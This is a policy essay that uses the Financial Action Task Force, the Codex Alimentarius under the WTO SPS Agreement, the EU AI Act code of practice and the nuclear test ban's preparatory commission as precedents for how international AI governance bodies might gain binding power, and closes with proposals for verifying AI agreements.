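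The task force changes practice much less than it changes laws. According to its official history, many governments took a "tick-box approach", passing the right laws without making them work. Giles Thomson, who became president in 2026, said that evaluators had rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. In an article for the Yale Law & Policy Review, Al-Jarani objects that poor countries cannot spare the resources to apply the standards but risk being blacklisted if they ignore them. In October 2026 the task force agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with less capacity. This took more than 30 years, perhaps because the countries most burdened by the standards had the least say in them.

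### Thirty years of expiry dates

For its first three decades, the task force had an expiry date, and ministers had to decide each time whether it would continue, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. Such a date looks like a good safeguard against a body outgrowing its purpose.

FATF's members extended its mandate for longer periods as they gave it more tasks. In October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, they added terrorist financing, and within months they had issued special recommendations on it. In 2004 they extended the mandate for a record eight years. The Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reports that they justified the length partly by the work added in 2001. In 2012 they added the financing of weapons of mass destruction and renewed the mandate until 2020. In April 2019 ministers removed the expiry date. FATF's *Mandate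 of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) gives as the reason that the body had "evolved from a temporary forum" into a lasting commitment.

This pattern fits the objection quite well. A crisis created a demand, an expert body had a plan ready, and its larger task became an argument for extending its mandate. In March 2019 the UN Security Council went further and required every country to criminalize terrorist financing, even when the money has no link to a particular attack, as the task force had recommended.

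Governments chose each extension openly, so as far as the members were concerned this was authorised expansion, not something the staff did by stealth. The secretariat had grown only to about 50 people by 2019, and it works under the instructions of a president whom the members appoint. The expiry date failed to limit the task force because the members who could have let it lapse were satisfied with it. They decide by consensus, so a single determined government could have made renewal very difficult. The countries with the most reason to object were not members, so they had no vote on renewal and the expiry date did not help them.

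The United States was among the satisfied members. At the 2019 meeting, held in Washington during Trump's first term, the American official Billingslea argued for an open-ended mandate and proposed that ministers meet every four years. They settled on every two, which kept a regular occasion to reconsider the task force even though the mandate no longer had an end date. The mandate also allows members to agree on new tasks without waiting for a renewal. Ministers put a new emphasis on fraud when they met in April 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *FATF Ministers reiterate commitment to tackle illicit finance through coordinated action* (2026). American officials still take part, and the Treasury published a favourable account of the June 2026 meeting.

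### From a study of bitcoin to a licence

The task force's handling of cryptocurrencies is especially relevant to AI, because it began with research into a new technology and ended with a licensing rule. In June 2014 it published a study of the risks of virtual currencies such as bitcoin. It then issued guidance for governments, aimed mainly at the exchanges where people trade virtual currency for ordinary money. In 2018 the members amended the recommendations themselves to cover virtual assets, and in 2019 they specified that governments should license or register the businesses that exchange, transfer or hold such assets for customers, and supervise them.

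Within five years a risk study had led to a worldwide standard requiring certain technology companies to get official permission to operate. Billingslea counted the new standards among the achievements of the American presidency of the FATF. The next stage is enforcement, and in October 2026 the Plenary agreed to a new review of countries with large virtual-asset markets, with faster follow-up for those that have fallen behind, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

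Two features of the case weaken the comparison with AI. First, national governments issue the licences, and some had begun to regulate exchanges before the task force told them to. Second, the rule applies to businesses that handle other people's money, and governments have long licensed such businesses. It does not require permission to write new cryptocurrency software. An equivalent rule for AI might cover companies that sell access to powerful models and leave research alone. That would still be a form of licensing, but a less restrictive one than accelerationists fear.

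### What AI has in place of the dollar

The task force could turn advice into pressure because a few of its members control access to the world's main currencies. A bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars usually needs an account with a bank that can use the American payment system, and the US government decides what checks that second bank must make. The European Union and Britain have similar influence over access to the euro and the pound, and small countries have no good substitute for these currencies.

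Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for similar leverage. As well as restricting exports to countries without certified rules, Belfield suggests that governments could stop domestic developers that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a very large training run. He thinks governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, far fewer than the thousands of banks that apply financial standards. But while a bank is harmed as soon as it loses its dollar account, a buyer cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has. Chip restrictions therefore work slowly, and mainly against those who need the newest chips.

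Cloud computing is closer to banking, because a customer rents computing power continuously and the provider can end the service at any time. Belfield describes duties that would require American companies to tell their government about very large computing jobs they run for foreign customers. Like banks, cloud companies would then have to know who their customers are and what they might be doing. Access to finished models can also disappear overnight, as the users of Fable 5 found in June 2026. Those users could turn to competing models, however, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

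It is also uncertain whether this kind of pressure could influence the countries that matter most in AI. The task force has grey-listed some of its own members, including Türkiye and South Africa, but never a G7 country. Its method works best on countries that need foreign finance more than foreign banks need their business. In AI, the United States controls much of the supply of chips and cloud services, and China has strong models and is trying to make its own chips. An AI blacklist could put real pressure on a smaller country that wanted to host large data centres, but it would affect a Chinese developer much less, and an American one not at all unless the US government agreed.

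Markets are also less likely to enforce an AI body's findings on their own. Banks have to judge the risk of every foreign partner, so they have a reason to act when the task force publishes a country's name. A chip maker has no similar reason to turn down a profitable sale because a testing institute reported poor results. A government would probably have to forbid the sale, in an open decision that voters and courts could challenge. Insurers and large corporate customers might behave more like banks, so their decisions could be an early sign of drift toward binding control.

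Some supporters of AI governance want to copy the task force deliberately. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. They name the task force as one of their models, along with the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and describe the plan as extending a system of standards, licensing and liability to the whole world. These supporters favour the outcome that the objection predicts. Unlike in the task force's own history, governments would write the penalties into the design at the start, so they would know what they were joining. Countries left outside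 would again face rules they had not approved.

A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, draws a more limited lesson from the task force, which is that governments can create a new body quickly if they first agree on what it has to do. The former official wants an AI institution with its own technical experts, independent evaluations and mandatory registers of risks, and also mentions the 2021 OECD agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, which unravelled after Trump withdrew the United States on his return to office. A task force for AI would need American chips and cloud services to make its penalties effective, so an American government that disliked it could weaken it in the same way.

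## Food safety standards: a voluntary code given legal force by a trade treaty

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), set up in 1963 by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO), writes international food standards. It still can't order a government to do anything, and it has no tool like the lists the Financial Action Task Force publishes to put pressure on countries. But a trade treaty that took effect in 1995 gave its standards legal weight. If a treaty did the same for AI testing methods, those methods would gain legal weight even if the testers had neither asked for nor wanted a larger mandate.

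### Standards that governments could ignore

Codex's members are governments. Their delegates adopt standards by consensus or by vote, usually after expert committees run by FAO and WHO have assessed the science. Many of the standards are uncontroversial, such as those for wheat flour, canned crab and couscous. The disputes are mostly about maximum residue limits, the highest concentrations of a drug or pesticide that Codex recommends allowing in a food.

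Before the treaty, governments were supposed to notify Codex when they accepted a standard, and they could list deviations. Few notified it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's report on its 1991 session names five countries that had replied about food standards and eight that had replied about pesticide limits. Two years later, about 10 per cent of members had accepted the pesticide limits under a revised procedure, according to the Commission's 1993 report. These figures understate Codex's influence, because a ministry could copy a standard without notifying Codex. Still, they suggest few governments saw any reason to commit themselves.

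### What Article 3 says

The treaty is the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement). It covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from unsafe food, pests and disease. Every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which opened in 1995, has to accept it. Governments had sometimes used health rules to keep out foreign farm goods, and the negotiators wanted a way to tell real precautions from disguised protectionism. Codex already had many standards that they could compare national rules against.

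Under Article 3 of the WTO text, members "shall base" their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, with some exceptions. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, later read the article as giving a government three options:

1. It can adopt a rule that conforms to the Codex standard. The rule is then presumed to comply with the treaty, although another country can try to prove otherwise.
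2. It can base its rule on the standard but use only some of its elements. It loses the presumption, but a country that complains still has to make its case first.
3. It can choose a higher level of protection than the standard provides. It then needs a scientific justification, which in practice means a risk assessment that supports the rule.

So the agreement allows strict rules, but it makes the Codex standard the safest choice for a government that wants to avoid a trade dispute.

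At their 1995 session, Codex's members welcomed the new role as a "significant recognition" of their work, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's report, and agreed that Codex should keep its own objectives and procedures. But their old standards now had consequences that their drafters had not planned for.

### The hormone vote

Farmers in the United States and Canada gave cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Communities (EC), the forerunner of the EU, restricted the practice in 1981 and banned it in 1988, citing the risk of cancer. The ban also covered imported meat. In 1995, soon after the SPS Agreement took effect, Codex considered whether to adopt draft limits for five of these hormones.

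Spain, speaking for the EU's member countries, asked to postpone the decision until after a scientific conference later that year. The motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with five abstentions. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, and a majority agreed. Codex adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The EC, which attended only as an observer, said the secret ballot contradicted Codex's promise of more transparency and cast doubt on the value of its work.

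That October a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were "not binding on codex member countries" (Hansard, 1995). She was right about Codex, but the EC's members had also joined the WTO, whose rules now referred to Codex standards. They had accepted the WTO treaty without knowing what standards Codex would go on to adopt. Within a year Codex adopted the hormone limits, which most of them had voted to postpone.

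### "Based on" and "conform to"

The United States and Canada brought complaints to the WTO in 1996, and a panel found against the EC in August 1997. It held that a rule "based on" a Codex standard had to provide the same level of protection as the standard, and that a government departing from the standard had to justify doing so. Under this reading, a recommendation that Codex had adopted by a margin of four votes would have become almost binding.

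The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (January 1998). It gave three reasons. In ordinary English, a rule can be based on a standard without following all of it. The treaty also uses the two phrases in different places, which suggests that its drafters meant different things by them. And the treaty describes common standards as a goal for the future, whereas the panel's reading would have made them compulsory immediately. That reading would "transform those standards, guidelines and recommendations into binding norms", and the judges would not assume that sovereign states had accepted such a heavy duty without much clearer wording.

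They also put the burden of proof back on the complaining country, so the EC would have to answer only after the United States and Canada had made a plausible case.

The EC still lost, because the treaty requires every food safety rule to rest on a risk assessment, and the judges found that the EC's studies did not reasonably support its ban. They did not require proof of a minimum level of risk, and said that an assessment could consider real-world as well as laboratory conditions. They also rejected the panel's suggestion that the ban was meant to protect European beef producers, who were not allowed to use the hormones either.

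The EC would probably have lost this case even without the Codex limits. The duty to have a risk assessment comes from the treaty itself, and the ban on a sixth hormone, melengestrol acetate, failed the same test although Codex had set no limit for it. The Codex limits did give the complainants support from an international body, and they would have protected any government that copied them.

The EC kept its ban. In 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against about $117 million of European trade a year, and Canada against a smaller amount. The sides eventually settled, with Europe opening its market to more beef from untreated cattle. Europe's market was large enough to absorb the losses from refusing to comply, but a small country that depends on a few exports might have changed its law.

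### Ractopamine and the fight over votes

The next big dispute was about ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Major meat exporters wanted a Codex limit because it would make other countries' bans easier to challenge, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. The EU, China and Russia opposed the drug, and delegates failed to agree in 2010 and again in 2011. After the second failure, American officials complained that politics had clouded the decision. Their statement, published by the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), also said Codex was founded under the SPS Agreement. Codex is in fact about three decades older, but the error shows how closely American officials had come to link the two.

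In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. The EU requested a secret ballot, 17 years after the EC had objected to one. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), written by the American delegation, members voted 92 to 41 to use a secret ballot, 68 to 64 to hold the vote, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. UN News (2012) reported seven abstentions and a limit for muscle of 10 micrograms per kilogram.

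eFeedLink's *EU against international limit on ractopamine* (2012) reported that the EU said it would keep its ban, including on imports. Taiwan, which was already easing its own ban, said it would use the result only as a reference.

The number of votes cast rose from 69 on the hormone limits to 143 on ractopamine, though Codex had gained members in the meantime. Europe had opposed growth hormones well before the treaty, so the treaty did not create the disagreement, but it made the outcome matter more to both sides. The American delegation, though on the winning side, said that adopting standards by vote should be a rare exception.

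The dispute also spread to earlier stages of the process. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking the experts to assess another growth drug, zilpaterol, because the EU would block the standard anyway. The United States objected to judging a substance before anyone had studied it. After legal advice, Codex put the drug on the experts' list. Opponents had more success against a hormone that increases cows' milk production. Its draft limits had been waiting for final approval since 1995 and were still not approved after a long debate in 2015, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

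The AI institutes could face the same problem. The Network's members agree fairly easily on good practice because little depends on it. If their guidance decided who could sell a model, governments would have reason to fight over each sentence and over which dangers the institutes study. That might slow the growth of binding rules, but it could also damage the research.

The United States has been wary of this process when it was on the losing side. In the late 1990s, Codex members adopted guidelines by 46 votes to 16. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's record, the United States, supported by Chile, India and others, called it "highly inappropriate" to do so before governments could consider the legal effects under the WTO agreements. That objection had a real basis, and American officials now say something similar about AI bodies.

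### The EU's AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act contains a similar arrangement. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to document those models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

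The Act sets these duties in general terms and relies on two kinds of text for the details. The first is a code of practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies and others, and which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the code to show that it is meeting its legal duties. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The second is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

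A company that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In this respect the code has more legal force than a Codex standard, because in a WTO dispute the complaining country has to make its case first. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act and prove in another way that it does.

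Critics can also point out that Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped lead the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security. He therefore assesses risks for governments and also helped write the text that companies use to show they are obeying the law. But the EU chose him openly, and neither he nor the report gained any power to enforce the code.

### What the Commission can enforce

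The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it.

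The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. A request does not mean the company has broken the law, but if its answers are insufficient, the office can go on to evaluate the model itself.

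This falls short of licensing, because a company can release a model without the Commission's permission. But the Commission can act against the model afterwards, and a developer that expects this may well want to agree on its test methods with the AI Office first.

Legislators delayed most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Standard-setters can therefore influence when a law starts to apply as well as what it requires in practice.

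### Do any laws cite the institutes' methods?

The AI Act's requirement for state-of-the-art testing protocols is the most likely way for the Network's guidance to gain legal influence, but the Act does not specify who should write those protocols. If the AI Office judged a company's tests against the guidance, the Network would gain that influence in much the same way as Codex did.

Some American state laws also refer to outside standards. Texas gives certain companies a legal defence if they follow NIST's risk management framework or another recognised one. California requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, but does not tell them which to adopt. None of these three laws makes an evaluation method written by an AI institute or the Network compulsory. The NIST framework comes closest, but it mainly covers how an organisation manages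 risk and predates CAISI's work on testing.

AI standards could also gain legal force through an existing treaty, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which has a rule like Article 3 for product regulations outside food safety. Governments that regulate a product must generally use relevant international standards as a basis, and a regulation that follows them gets a similar presumption. A government might one day argue that an AI testing standard counts as one of these. The Network's guidance would probably not qualify, because the treaty defines an international body as one that is open to all WTO members, and the Network has only ten members. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has much wider membership, would have a better chance. It is also unclear whether the agreement, which covers goods, applies to a model that people use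 over the internet.

Enforcement through the WTO is also weaker than it was in the hormones case. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals at the end of 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges. A country that loses a case can now often avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear it. A powerful state can therefore weaken this route even after it has signed the treaty.

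### Whose decision was it?

Codex's standards gained legal force because governments ratified a treaty, and most of those governments were already Codex members, so this was not mission creep in the usual sense. But they made the decision in trade negotiations, where food safety was one item in a large package, and a government could not join the WTO without accepting the SPS Agreement. Governments did consent to the package, but that is weak evidence that each would have accepted the SPS Agreement alone.

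The experts who wrote the earlier standards had no such choice. They were writing for governments that could accept, adapt or ignore the standards, and some might have written more cautiously, or refused to compromise, if they had expected the texts to be used as evidence in trade disputes. AI institutes are in the same position because they cannot stop a legislature from citing what they publish.

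Legislators can limit the problem by citing a particular edition of a standard, so that later changes have no legal effect until the legislature approves them. Article 3 instead refers to international standards "where they exist", which includes any that Codex adopts later. This keeps the law up to date but lets whoever writes the standards make future decisions. The choice is harder in AI, where a test method may be obsolete within a year and a legislature may need longer than that to approve a new one.

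## The nuclear test ban: a preparatory commission that is still preparatory

In 1976, seismologists began meeting in Geneva to design a way to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, years before governments negotiated one. The experts who wrote the early Codex standards, by contrast, did not know that a trade treaty would later use them. Much of the seismologists' design went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty is still not in force, and the body that runs its monitoring stations is still officially a preparatory commission. The seismologists' work is the closest precedent for current research on how to check AI agreements that do not yet exist.

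### Why governments needed seismologists

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so detecting a rival's test requires telling the two apart. In September 1957 the United States carried out the first underground test that kept all its radioactive products below the surface. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, announced that seismic signals had travelled no more than 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who took part in much of what followed, recounts the episode in *The GSE Story*.

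The choice of figure mattered politically because, if signals faded within 400 kilometres, a ban would need many foreign stations inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow was unlikely to accept. The agency that ran the tests also told the public whether anyone could monitor a ban on them.

In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that instruments could easily detect explosions in the air, on the surface or in the ocean. For underground tests, the British proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, which would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to visit the rest, which the Soviet side put at about 20 a year and the American side at about 100. Governments never built the system. In 1963 they banned tests everywhere except underground, where the experts had found them hardest to monitor.

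### The Group of Scientific Experts

Specialists continued to meet occasionally in Geneva. After a 1973 meeting, two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that such meetings would achieve nothing, and they wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set one up, known as the Group of Scientific Experts.

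The group had to specify a global network of seismic stations, either existing or planned by governments, along with the links to carry their data and the centres to analyse it, and estimate the costs. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre whose scientists took part, described the purpose as helping to verify a "potential" test ban. Diplomats would decide whether to have a ban. Governments appointed the members and renewed the mandate, and the group could not oblige any country to install an instrument or share a recording.

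The group's early members came from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, both Germanys, Japan, India, Pakistan and Egypt, among others, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986. India and Pakistan helped design a system for a treaty that neither has signed. According to a progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1991), as the Geneva body was by then called, the group had met 32 times by August 1991.

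The experts divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal a station detected, with measurements such as arrival time and strength. Level II was the full recording, which stations would send only on request because the telex lines of the 1970s could carry very little data. The group then ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

- In 1984 stations exchanged the short summaries, mainly over the network that national weather services use.
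- In 1991 they also sent full recordings over faster links. Up to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area, analysed the results.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, collected and analysed data continuously. More than 50 countries contributed stations, data or staff. The centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events.

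Like the joint tests that the AI institutes ran in 2024 and 2025, the seismologists' tests were tests of method, and nobody used them to accuse a government of anything. But seismologists could record an earthquake's waves from across a border without anyone's permission, while an institute can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees.

### From a design to a treaty

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The negotiators' mandate required them to take the group's work into account (text published by the Acronym Institute). During the negotiations, the group's Norwegian scientific secretary drew lessons from the third test for the future monitoring system (Ringdal 1996, in *Monitoring a CTBT*).

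The influence is visible in the treaty's seismic network. Plans for the third test called for 58 primary seismic stations, 93 auxiliary ones and one central data centre. The treaty provides for 50 primary stations, 120 auxiliary ones and one central data centre in Vienna. Negotiators added three other kinds of monitoring, for sound in the ocean, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The prototype centre in Virginia transferred its software to Vienna in stages, finishing early in 2002. Many of the experts later joined the new secretariat or represented their governments on its verification committee.

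The group's expertise probably made the negotiations shorter and the treaty better, but the timing suggests that it did not make governments want a ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a ban in the late 1970s, which failed even though the group already existed. It worked for 18 years before the negotiations of 1994, and those became possible because the Cold War had ended and the largest nuclear powers had begun to suspend their tests. A critic of AI bodies could still fairly say that this is how preparation turns into an institution, since a group with no power worked out a plan, its members were on hand when diplomats needed one, and some of them then found jobs carrying it out.

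The Geneva conference worked by consensus, and its talks ended on 9 August 1996 without reaching it, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international movement of doctors against nuclear weapons. India was the main opponent. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Defenders of sovereignty fear this sort of manoeuvre, which got round India's veto. But the vote only opened the treaty for signature, and India, which did not sign, has no obligations under it.

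### Forty-four names

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the Geneva conference and had nuclear reactors. Several nuclear powers insisted on this rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

The treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nearly every state outside this group of 44 has ratified the treaty. With Tonga, which ratified in July 2026, it has 179 parties.

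The signatories set up the Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna the following March. The Commission goes by the initials CTBTO, for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which will not legally exist until the treaty takes effect. The Commission's two tasks, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), are to have the verification system ready by then and to promote signature and ratification.

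The second task is unusual, and it makes the Commission a good test of the claim that staff and friendly governments will push a body towards greater powers, because here the members told the staff to push. Ratifying governments also hold regular conferences on how to bring the treaty into force, the fourteenth of them in September 2025. After nearly 30 years of open campaigning, the states whose refusal keeps the treaty out of force have not changed their positions, except for Russia, which has moved further from the treaty.

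The Commission can't carry out inspections until the treaty is in force, because they need approval from an Executive Council that does not exist yet. Under a treaty in force, if the monitoring stations recorded something suspicious, a party could demand an explanation and then request an on-site inspection. If at least 30 of the 51 governments on the Council approved, a team would search up to 1,000 square kilometres for evidence.

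The Commission can only rehearse inspections until the treaty is in force, as its head, Robert Floyd, confirmed in an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). It held full-scale exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The third took place in Namibia in November 2026, with about 250 experts and some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). Organisers planted evidence at a site with no nuclear material, and one team played the inspectors while others played the inspected state.

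### A network that is nearly finished

The treaty calls for 337 monitoring facilities, of which 321 are stations and 16 are laboratories. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified that 307 of them, 293 stations and 14 laboratories, met its technical requirements. Progress has nearly stopped. CTBTO (2025) counted 292 certified stations in June 2025 and only one new certification in the previous two years. The Commission certified one more station, in China, before the end of the year. Work had not started on 13 others.

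The staff grew from 312 to 325 during 2025. That year's budget was about $139.3 million, and in November members set the same amount for 2026, with no allowance for inflation. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership* (2025), an announcement by the government that chaired the budget talks, mentioned "widely disparate views" on the total. Members are paying more slowly. By the end of 2025 they had paid 84.3 per cent of that year's dues in dollars, down from 95.4 per cent a year earlier.

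Much of the equipment is ageing. The Commission carried out or completed 62 replacement projects in 2025 and warned that it could not keep running instruments past their useful life. According to VCDNP (2024), a research centre in Vienna, some signatories argue that until the treaty takes effect, the network is provisional and serves only for qualification purposes. They are using the word "preparatory" to limit spending, which shows that members can use a body's founding terms to restrict it decades later.

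The Commission depends on consent even for the stations it already has. Of the 89 countries that host them, only 42 have an agreement in force that settles matters such as taxes and customs duties on the equipment.

### New uses for the data

The Commission has nonetheless become more useful and influential than its legal position suggests. Its stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first was in October 2006, when the network was far from complete. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with an explosion in North Korea. The Commission sends its data and analysis to the signatories, who judge for themselves what happened. The UN Security Council imposed penalties under its own powers, and North Korea had never signed the test ban. As in finance, other institutions attached consequences to what a technical body reported.

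Members have also added tasks. The seismic and underwater stations can help detect earthquakes that cause tsunamis, and after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami governments allowed the secretariat to send data to warning centres. Cuba and Peru signed such agreements in 2025, bringing the total to 22. Scientists in 13 countries also have free access to some of the data for their own research.

Governments approved this growth beyond the Commission's original purpose, and it gave the Commission no means of compelling anyone. If the AI Network grew in the same way, it might supply test results to hospitals or emergency services without gaining any power over developers.

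States that might test face some pressure not to. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. The monitoring system is not the only reason for the drop. The United States last tested in 1992, four years before the treaty, and governments had other reasons to stop, including better computer simulation and public anger about fallout. But the network has made it much harder to test in secret. Floyd told reporters in April 2026 that any country testing a weapon would find that "it will be known to all" (AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026)). The likelihood of being detected gives even governments that have not ratified the treaty a reason not to test.

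### Washington, Moscow and the threat to test again

President Bill Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, making the United States the first country to do so (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). In October 1999 the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favour, 51 against and 67 needed. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small or muffled tests, and they worried that American weapons might become unreliable without testing. The Commission's staff had been at work for only two and a half years, so most of the monitoring network did not yet exist when the senators voted. No president has asked the Senate to vote again since the network was built.

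The American government has nonetheless remained partly involved in the system. Under George W. Bush it stopped paying for inspection work but kept funding the monitoring stations. Donald Trump's first administration announced that it would not seek ratification. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Joe Biden's administration reversed this on paper but changed nothing in practice. In 2025 the United States still made voluntary contributions to the Commission, and American specialists supplied analysis software that 25 national data centres helped to test. This partial involvement resembles CAISI's place in the Network.

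Russia said it withdrew its ratification in 2023 to put itself on an equal footing with the United States. But it still operates all 32 monitoring facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, and its experts took part in the Namibian exercise.

The restraint on testing looks less secure. On 30 October 2025 Trump said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both countries deny it. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. Floyd travelled to Moscow to argue against testing with the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, and offered to meet the American secretary of state. On 31 August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the General Assembly that a new test could set off an arms race.

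At a Commission meeting in November 2026, Iran's envoy said that the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites could delay the treaty further, according to *Diamnya lembaga-lembaga internasional tentang agresi terhadap Iran mempertanyakan kredibilitas mereka* (2026), an Indonesian-language report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. Iran signed the treaty in 1996 but had not ratified it in the almost 30 years before the attacks.

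### Two lessons from one treaty

The history offers some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Critics can point out that technical preparation led to a treaty with compulsory inspections. The seismologists' group had a mandate that never mentioned the terms of such a treaty, but everyone involved knew what the data was for. When the politics changed, negotiators already had a tested design, and a treaty text was ready within about two and a half years. Governments opposed to a nuclear test ban would have been right to see the seismologists' work as a step towards one.

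Defenders of preparatory work can reply that it did not lead to binding control here because the treaty was not ratified. The Commission has a global network, hundreds of staff and the open support of most of the world, but it cannot send inspectors to a site. Its staff trained inspectors and waited for ratification instead of trying to act without it.

The test ban has not entered into force because its drafters required ratification by 44 named states, a condition the next treaty need not repeat. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by three named governments and any 40 others, and it was in force within two years. If any 44 ratifications had been enough, the test ban would have been in force long ago, though it would still not bind the United States, China or North Korea. An AI treaty could name the United States and China, which would give each of them a veto over its entry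 into force. Sovereignty-first critics could ask for such a clause in exchange for allowing preparatory work, and those who want binding limits on AI have good reason to resist it.

Critics could also object that "preparatory" has not meant temporary. Governments created the Commission to prepare for the treaty's entry into force, which may never happen, and they still fund it every year. Supporters would reply that members get earthquake data, tsunami warnings and monitoring of nuclear tests in return. Members who want a preparatory body to end need to set an end date, and the Financial Action Task Force's history suggests that even this may not be enough.

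### Checking AI agreements before they exist

Research on verifying AI agreements is at roughly the stage seismic monitoring had reached before 1976. Individual researchers publish proposals, but no intergovernmental group has a mandate to turn them into a verification system.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, looked at three things governments might want to check: where the chips are, whether a data centre is secretly running a very large training job, and whether a country has tested the model it claims to have tested. They concluded that verification was probably feasible even in the near term, given strong political will. Most of the methods would need years of research, but physical access could often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras.

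A year later a working paper from the research organisation RAND went into more detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divided the problem much as nuclear inspectors do. A verifier has to check that the declared work is what its owner says it is, and also that there is no undeclared work elsewhere. They described six largely independent ways of doing this:

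1. security features inside the chips
2. devices that observe the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
4. programmes for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

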